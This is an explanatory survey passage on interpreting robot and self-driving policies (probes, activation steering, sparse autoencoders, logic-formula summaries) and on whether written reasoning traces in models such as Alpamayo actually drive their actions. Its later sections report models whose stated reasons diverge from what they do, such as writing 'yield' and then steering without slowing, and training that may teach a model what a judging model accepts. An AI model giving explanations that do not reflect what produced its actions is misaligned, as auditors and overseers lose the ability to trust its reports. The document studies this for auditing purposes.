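In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% farther on average when the "fast" groups of neurons were activated than when the "slow" ones were, though the size of the effect varied a lot between settings. The team also tested a version of π0 on a real arm. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table. In another task, activating "slow" neurons reduced the size of the movements, but the researchers only calculated these steered movements and had the arm carry out the unsteered ones, so only the height test shows a real arm responding to the change. Activating "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast.

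Steering had more effect than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction. But Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a direction can change. Neurons associated with "up" in one context may do something different in another, and a "slow" group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues combine probes and steering in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They use linear probes to read features relevant to action, then make small changes to the activations to control those features. If a probe's output is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector, the smallest change to $h$ that raises the output by $c$ is $c\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. A small change is less likely to disturb other features the activations represent.

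### Features that describe events, and features that describe one scene

A single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active features:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ different from zero.}$$

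Each feature has a direction $d_i$ and an activity level $z_i$. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, so researchers then try to work out what each one represents by looking at the moments when it is most active.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and OpenVLA. They examined 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 interpretable because their activity matched a recognisable event or scene. One feature in π0.5 became active when the gripper was above the object it was about to grasp. Another switched on 16 times while a robot moved eight bottles, each time as a bottle or the destination came into view.

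Most features were much narrower than these, responding to one training demonstration or a few similar scenes. A person could say what they represented, but they were of little use elsewhere. To sort thousands of features, the researchers labelled 30 clear examples as general or memorised, then trained a classifier on four measurements, including how many episodes each feature appeared in and how often it switched on.

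| Model and fine-tuning data | Features | General | Memorised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, LIBERO (130 simulated tasks) | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) | 6,987 (97.4%) |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 varied tasks) | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) | 5,930 (89.2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal (a subset of LIBERO) | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) | 9,347 (99.6%) |

The exact percentages depend on a classifier that was trained on very few examples, none of them ambiguous. The comparison between datasets is more informative and suggests that varied training data produces more general features.

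An inspector would want to know whether a policy relies on memorised features. The Tufts researchers suspected that their VLA had partly memorised the three-block puzzle, but their only evidence was its behaviour. Swann and colleagues suggest that a monitor could warn people of this reliance before the robot fails.

The researchers also steered the robot with two of the general features. When they strengthened the feature for being above an object, the robot moved to the right object in three different tasks but hovered without picking it up. When they strengthened a feature associated with carrying, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. These results are convincing because the robot behaved as expected from the researchers' descriptions of the features. However, many other features with equally clear patterns of activity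 had weak or unpredictable effects.

### When interventions fail

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and what it leaves out can be important. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation while the robot worked. At one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA selects each part of a movement from 256 possible values, so a slight error can lead it to select the wrong one. These errors accumulate until the robot stalls. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded more than 95% of the time in the same test.

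Jin and colleagues then used a gentler method that changed one feature at a time and kept everything the autoencoder had not captured. They switched off features whose activity changed at important moments, such as a grasp or a release, and switched off randomly chosen features for comparison.

| Part of the model | Normal success rate | Chosen feature off | Random feature off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
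| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the chosen features mattered and the random ones didn't, as one would hope. The results for π0.5 are harder to interpret. In its vision-language part, no single feature made much difference, possibly because several features carry the same information. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working. Because nearly all of these features had the same effect, the test reveals little about what each one does.

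Grant and colleagues had similar trouble with single features. Switching one off had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tested. The policy may therefore still use a feature when switching it off has no effect, and a complete failure doesn't prove that the feature's label is right.

Smaller changes can be more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one action-expert feature by half in each of two tasks, the robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 50 attempts. However, one of the two features came from the random sample, not from their method for choosing features. On a real arm, suppressing certain features made the gripper stop farther from the chips it had been told to approach, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They limited the strength of these changes because a badly chosen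 one could make the arm move violently and hurt someone, a risk that reading a logical derivation does not carry.

In a much larger intervention, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations in π0.5's action expert during one task and copied them into the same place during another. The robot followed the path of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before copying the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper, whether or not anything was there.

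The researchers conclude that the policy ties its movements to fixed coordinates instead of to objects, and that this explains why VLAs often fail when an object moves slightly. The experiment supports only part of this. They replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left almost no computation that could have corrected the path. The arm would have gone to the old position even if the earlier layers normally tracked the object perfectly. Without the copied activations, the real arm went to the object's new position. The safer conclusion is that these last layers already contain a particular path through space, so finding out why the robot chose that path requires looking at earlier layers.

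### Changing the target and tracing the training data

The most precise control in these studies comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). A gripper's position takes three numbers to describe, but each feature in a sparse autoencoder has only one, so the autoencoder tends to split the position among many features. The researchers instead used small blocks of numbers, usually three per block, that switch on and off together. They trained this system on about 52 million activations.

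In one test, researchers told a real robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, but changed the features at the word for that object to make the robot choose a different one. The robot chose the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93% of them. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same data, the robot chose the other object 88% of the time and finished the task 75% of the time. Both methods needed changes to only two or three features on average.

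This is close to changing glass(cup) to stoneware(cup) in a hybrid, except that an automated search had to find where to make the change. When the researchers changed the objects' perceived positions, however, features from the ordinary autoencoder carried over to new scenes more successfully than the blocks did.

The researchers also traced a behaviour back to its training data. They found a feature in π0.5 that became active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp, and searched the DROID demonstrations for moments that activated it. They then trained a new copy of the model without letting it learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

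To test the new copy, they closed its gripper by hand just before a grasp and measured how long it took to reopen. It took 12.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for a model trained on everything. When they used other selection methods to remove the same amount of data, the averages were 3.5 to 5.7 seconds. (The paper's text gives averages of 14.3 and 1.9 seconds, for fewer trials.) The new copy still completed all 20 ordinary trials, so the missing data seems to have mainly affected its ability to recover.

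The NTSB's reports on the Tempe investigation don't connect the classifier's errors to any training examples, and a logical derivation can't do this either.

Other researchers are using features to study why policies fail. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a policy's activations during successes with those during "state hallucination", which is roughly when the policy acts as if the scene were different from what it is. Some features were more strongly associated with these failures, and others with success. These associations could help an inspector recognise the problem, but they don't by themselves show that the features cause it.

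### Fitting rules to a trained policy

Researchers can also summarise a policy without examining the network's internals. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2025) presents TLNet, which searches for a short temporal-logic formula that describes a policy's observed behaviour. Weighted temporal logic gives each condition in the formula a number that shows its importance.

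People first supply a list of eight to ten predicates, such as whether the robot is at its goal. TLNet then fits a formula with two equally important parts, a task that the robot must eventually complete and a constraint that it must always respect. In a navigation problem where the robot had to avoid a moving "chaser", the most common result was:

$$0.5\,\mathbf{F}(\text{at goal})\ \wedge\ 0.5\,\mathbf{G}(\neg\,\text{touching chaser}).$$

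TLNet learns such a formula from examples of what the policy does and doesn't do. The researchers recorded 500 attempts by the trained policy and 500 by a robot that moved at random. For each attempt $\tau$, a formula $\phi$ produces a score $r(\phi, \tau)$, which should be positive for the policy and negative for the random robot. Training adjusts the weights to separate the two groups, and repeatedly removes the least important conditions to keep the formula short. The researchers set aside a fifth of the attempts to test the formula. The share of these that it assigned to the right group ranged from 87% to 99% across seven scenarios.

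The weights can reveal differences between similar policies. In a capture-the-flag game, one policy had learned to play against an opponent that always went for its flag, and another against an opponent that did so only sometimes. Both formulas had the constraint that the robot should be at the enemy flag or the opponent should be away from the robot's own flag. The condition about the robot's own flag had a weight of 0.70 for the first policy and 0.56 for the second, which makes sense because the first policy had more reason to defend.

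TLNet can also correct expectations based on how a policy was trained. When the researchers removed the reward for defeating the opponent, the formula hardly changed. The robot still had to defeat the opponent to protect its flag, so its behaviour stayed much the same. Someone who looked only at the rewards might have expected the robot to become less aggressive.

But a formula can separate a policy from random movement without describing how the policy works. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated arm that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues compared TLNet with other methods, which gave very different descriptions of the same policy:

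| Method | Formula in words | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLNet | The block eventually reaches the target, and the gripper is always at the block or the block is at the target | 99% |
| Decision tree | The gripper never touches the obstacle | 99% |
| STONE, an earlier neural method | The block is always at the target | 97% |

The STONE formula can't be literally true, because the robot has to push the block to the target first. It still scores 97%, probably because the score is a weighted average over the whole attempt and doesn't require the formula to hold at every moment. The other two formulas are equally accurate but have almost nothing in common, so an inspector can't use accuracy to determine which of them, if either, resembles the network's computation. This is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

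TLNet also left out the rule about the obstacle, which a safety engineer would particularly want to see. Yuasa and colleagues think this happened because the gripper touched the obstacle too rarely in the recorded attempts. In the navigation problem, the other neural methods found only "eventually reach the goal" and scored 96%, while TLNet's formula, which included the chaser, scored 97%. Finding a safety rule therefore adds little to the score when a policy is compared with random movement. A better test would compare the policy with one that reached the goal but sometimes hit the chaser.

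TLNet takes only two to three minutes per policy once the attempts are recorded. So far, the researchers have used it only on simulated policies much simpler than a VLA, and they have not tested whether people understand the formulas. The capture-the-flag experiments with human readers give some reason to doubt that people would.

### Using these tools on a failed grasp

Suppose again that the Tufts VLA's gripper closes three centimetres to the left of a block. These tools could help an inspector narrow down the cause further than the recording alone allows. If a probe trained to read the block's position also placed it three centimetres too far left, that would suggest an error in perception. The inspector could then shift that reading to the right and see whether the gripper followed. If the probe gave the correct position but most of the active features belonged to one training scene,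 a memorised path would be more likely. If neither was true, the inspector would look at the action expert.

None of these studies carried out such a diagnosis from start to finish, and its answer would be less certain than a logical derivation. The Baxter robot could cite the exact rule that stopped it from picking up a block, whereas someone inspecting the VLA would have a probe that is sometimes wrong, features with approximate labels, and a change in behaviour that might have several causes.

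It would also take much more work. A derivation takes almost no work once the rules exist, while a probe needs labelled examples and a sparse autoencoder needs a large collection of activations. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and ran over 420,000 episodes. An engineer inspecting one model would need far fewer, but would still have to repeat much of the work for each new model, since the same intervention can have very different effects on OpenVLA and π0.5.

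After an accident, investigators could recompute the policy's activations if they had the exact network, the recorded inputs and any random noise the policy started from. They could then apply probes, or change a feature and see how the next movement command would have differed. They would need a simulator to find out whether the new command would have prevented the accident.

These methods can, however, examine parts of a robot that a derivation leaves out. They can test whether a network had information about an object's position and whether that information affected the movement, and they can sometimes identify which demonstrations led the robot to move that way. They could also help engineers debug hybrid robots. If a hybrid's perception network outputs glass(cup) for a stoneware cup, an engineer could look for the features that led to the mistake and search the training images for examples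 that activate them, perhaps many shiny glasses.

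## Robots that state their reasons in words

Some recent VLAs write a reasoning trace before they act, a text presented as their reasons, which anyone can read without probes or sparse autoencoders. In *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation*, NVIDIA advertises that the explanations from its Alpamayo family of driving models enable transparency and safety auditing. But an auditor can rely on such a text only if the reasons in it led to the action, and a network can write a plausible reason without using it to choose the action.

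### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It then generates a reasoning trace, followed by a path for the next six seconds or so. The paper writes the whole sequence as

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the path, a list of 64 points a tenth of a second apart. Each item depends on all the items before it. The trace comes before the path, so it can influence where the car goes. But the images come before the path too, and the network can also use them directly.

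NVIDIA's researchers criticise earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious, for causes that explain very little, such as sunny weather, and for reasons that refer to events later in the video, which no driver could have known about. In the dataset they used to train their own model, each trace links something visible at the time to a specific driving decision. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs, to improve the traces and make the paths match them.

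Compared with a version that output only a path, the reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These results don't show whether the model uses the text when it drives. Learning to write the text might instead have given the network a better internal representation of traffic, which would help even if the text had no effect on the path.

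Reasoning is also only one influence on how well a model drives. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator.

The newest versions don't always write a trace. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run in a car. It saves computation in routine driving by writing reasons only when it needs them, so investigators could have no trace to read after some crashes. Uber's software in Tempe planned no response to the pedestrian until 1.5 seconds before impact, and a model that misjudged a scene in the same way might classify it as routine and write nothing.

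In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles, so it now matters for these machines as well as cars whether its stated reasons are genuine.

### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning trace functional if it improves what the robot does, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. Alpamayo's better driving is evidence that its reasoning is functional, but not that it is faithful.

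To define faithfulness, the researchers divide the trace into three steps. The first, $z_1$, describes the scene. The second, $z_2$, justifies a manoeuvre. The third, $z_3$, names the decision with one label for speed and one for steering, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the step before it:

$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3 \to a,$$

where $o$ is what the car observes and $a$ is its path. The test is to overwrite one step and see whether the path changes as the new step implies. In symbols, a policy passes if, for every step $k$ and every replacement text $r$,

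$$P(\text{path} \mid o,\ \text{earlier steps},\ \text{step } k \text{ set to } r) = \sum_d P(d \mid r)\,P(\text{path} \mid d).$$

The left side is the probability of a path after someone replaces step $k$. On the right, $d$ ranges over the decisions $z_3$ could contain, and the sum is the probability of the path if the replacement led to the decision and the decision alone led to the path. If someone replaces the decision itself, $d$ is $r$. The observation $o$ doesn't appear on the right because, once the step has changed, the image must not affect the action by any other route. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the image suggested staying in the lane.

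No car could pass this test if it were applied literally. The instruction "turn right" doesn't give the position of the kerb, so the car's path has to depend on the image too. A more practical version would let the image determine how the car turns but not whether it turns.

### The fallen tree

In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. According to the car's reasoning trace, the next lane is clear and a dashed line allows the car to cross into it. The car then changes lanes. If these reasons caused the manoeuvre, the car should go straight on when someone removes the tree from the image.

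Suppose, though, that the network calculates the path directly from the image and writes the text separately. It would also go straight on without the tree. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to leave the tree in the image and change the text:

| Test | If the path depends on the trace | If the path bypasses the trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the tree and let the model write a new trace | Goes straight on | Goes straight on |
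| Keep the tree, but overwrite the trace with "the lane is clear" and "lane keeping" | Drives towards the tree | Changes lanes |

Removing the tree can still expose a false reason. If the car changes lanes on an empty road, the tree can't have caused the lane change.

The tester also has to work out which action the altered text implies. If a trace lists both a red light and a pedestrian as reasons to stop, the car should still stop when the mention of the pedestrian is deleted. An unchanged action is evidence of a bypass only when the altered text implies a different action.

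The second test also suggests why a designer might not want a perfectly faithful policy. A car that can respond directly to the image might avoid a tree that its text failed to mention. This would be safer on that occasion, but the text would mislead anyone investigating the manoeuvre.

Real models may fall somewhere in between, with text that has some effect on the path but is not the only thing that determines it. *GridDriver* (2026) presents a model that outputs a path, driving indicators and an explanation. Its developers intervened on the language and found that it influenced the planning, but problems remained with visual grounding and consistent reasoning.

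### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues looked for signs of a bypass in Alpamayo by comparing its outputs on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator used the camera image to judge whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each version's path was from the recorded path.

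Better paths were only weakly related to better reasons, which is somewhat surprising if the path depends on the trace. The later version's steering improved most reliably when its trace was also better, but it also improved when neither trace fitted the scene and when the earlier version had the better trace. When the two traces were similar, its control of speed improved about as much with reasons that didn't fit the scene as with reasons that did.

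This makes a bypass more plausible but doesn't prove one exists. Reinforcement learning might have left the text "slow down for the cyclist" unchanged and taught the network to brake more accurately in response to it. Overwriting the text would be a more direct test. Also, only one annotator judged the traces.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

The overwrite test is difficult to use as a training target, so Foutter and colleagues used a weaker requirement, consistency. They check five pairs:

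- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the decision labels
- the decision labels and the path
- the justification and the path

For each pair $(u,v)$, $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The score for the whole trace is

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v),$$

so a single disagreement reduces it to zero.

If each step produced the next, all five pairs should agree, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because a network could calculate the path directly from the image and use the same image to write a matching explanation. All five pairs would then agree, even though changing the text wouldn't change the path.

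The claim that consistency is necessary also assumes that the network uses words in the same sense as its readers. If the word "yield" always made a network accelerate, its path would depend on the trace but contradict what the trace means to readers. This would be much like a reasoning shortcut, with a word in place of a predicate.

To reward consistency, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates how likely each pair is to agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model from Google, labeled its training data. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The critic was 87% accurate on new examples, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

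The researchers then used the critic's score, along with the accuracy of the path, to train a driving model. They trained it on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Path error (lower is better) | Fully consistent traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
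| Agreement with expert reasoning, similar to Alpamayo's training | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and the critic's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The paper reports these results as improvements in faithfulness of 4% over rewarding expert-like reasoning and 18% over rewarding accurate paths alone, but both figures are differences in percentage points. The critic mainly brought the path closer to the text. The model trained on expert reasoning described the scene more accurately, with 77% of its descriptions matching the image, compared with 69% for the model trained with the critic.

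Gemini also judged these final results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. A consistency score also can't detect whether the model bypassed its stated reasoning. Another method in the comparison tested the reasoning with substitutes during training, which is closer to the overwrite test. Only 43.9% of its traces were fully consistent, about the same as with rewards for accurate paths alone. Its text may still have had more influence on the path, because the score doesn't measure that influence.

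In a further test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Gemini judged whether the reasons and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether the two responses matched:

| Model | Reasons responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
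| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper bases its claim of a 1.6-fold improvement on the last column. With so few scenes, that improvement amounts to about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models did badly. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

In the first two columns, the critic-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its stated reasons included the hazard in only 12. If Gemini judged these correctly, the car reacted to a hazard in at least nine scenes without giving it as a reason. This suggests that even after training for consistency, the image influenced the path in some way that the text didn't reflect.

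NVIDIA uses similar feedback for its own models. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the match between reasons and actions by 37%, and the quality of the reasons, as judged by another model, by 45%. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA built AlpaJudge, which is calibrated to human judgements, to score reasoning traces and supply rewards. Such scores can help developers find bad explanations, but an auditor still needs to know whether the vehicle's path depended on the stated reasons.

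### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Engineers can check each of a robot's movements against its stated plan just before it happens, instead of training the robot to keep to the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What You Say*, using a version of π0 that alternates between writing and moving. The text lists the whole plan, the completed steps and the next step. On familiar tasks the text was always right, and most failures came from the movements. For instance, the robot might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

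Their system works in three stages:

1. The VLA generates several possible sequences of movements for the next step of the plan.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A separate vision-language model compares the results with the written plan, and the robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

The check raised the success rate by 8% on familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, the system did up to 15% better than earlier methods.

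It also gives the text some control over the robot. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, the system would favour a sequence that picked up the butter, provided the VLA had generated one. But the check covers only the link between the plan and its outcome, not why the robot decided to pick up the soup first. The system also has to predict what each movement will do. It could do this in the researchers' simulated kitchen by running extra copies of the simulator, but a robot in a real kitchen would need a separate model of how objects behave.

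### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some developers think text is a poor medium for a robot's reasoning. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one written step may cover many chunks of movement, so it gives little guidance at any particular moment. Words are also bad at conveying exact shapes and motions. Their model instead produces a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, which they call continuous thoughts. It uses these to generate movements and never converts them into text.

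On two real robots, this approach raised the average success rate on subtasks by 40.4% and 26.3% compared with π0.5. In simulated tests where researchers had moved the objects, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. But in *ARC*, adding written explanations to π0.5's training data also produced very large gains, so it isn't clear which approach will work better.

The researchers call their vectors verifiable, meaning that another network can use them. During training, a second copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's, has to predict the right movements from the same vectors. This makes the vectors more likely to contain useful information, but it doesn't make them readable to a person.

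The design also removes one possible shortcut, since no chunk of movement has a separate input that would let it avoid the shared vectors. But the part that generates movements still receives the images and the instruction, so it could still bypass the vectors. Even if the vectors influence the action more than a typical written trace does, they could still be much harder to inspect, because an inspector would need probes or similar tools to interpret them.

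### Records that a decision has to pass through

A hybrid robot can be designed so that camera images affect its choice of action only through predicates. The household robot's planner receives predicates and no images, so overwriting glass(cup) changes which rules apply, whatever the camera shows. An engineer can confirm this by checking the planner's inputs, whereas finding out how much Alpamayo's path depends on the text would take many experiments.

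The guarantee covers only the choice of action and the limits the rules set. The controller that closes the hand may have its own access to the camera. Even the Baxter's derivations, which a program builds afterwards, cite rules and facts that constrained the plan. A written trace has no such connection to the action unless the robot's designers build one. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) observes that most earlier driving systems used reasoning mainly as an additional explanation, not as a separate intermediate step in producing the controls. Its own system separates reasoning from motion planning and uses the reasoning as an intermediate step.

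Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, and researchers at MIT have built something similar into a neural planner. Their system, CW-Net, explains a car's driving with short phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how the researchers insert a module into the middle of an existing planner to convert the network's internal information into named concepts. The final part of the planner must use these concepts to decide what the car does next, and the same concepts appear on a display.

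The explanations therefore come before the decision. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, makes the stronger claim that the final stage acts only on these concepts, which would mean that the image affects the planner's decision only through them. Any loss in performance seems to be small, since performance differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%.

CW-Net has some of the same weaknesses as a hybrid. People labelled the concepts in its training data, which should prevent many reasoning shortcuts, but a concept's numerical value could still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. A concept can also be false. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed that the planner was detecting a stopped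 vehicle that wasn't there. As with glass(cup), the explanation was faithful even though the fact was wrong, and here the faithful explanation helped people find the fault.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net showed that it wasn't. The published accounts agree that a backup braking system stopped the car, but differ slightly on why the planner didn't respond. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. Although the display covered only the planner, the safety driver learned enough from it to be more careful around cyclists. In larger online studies with driving situations from Las Vegas, the explanations also made people significantly better at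 predicting what the car would do.
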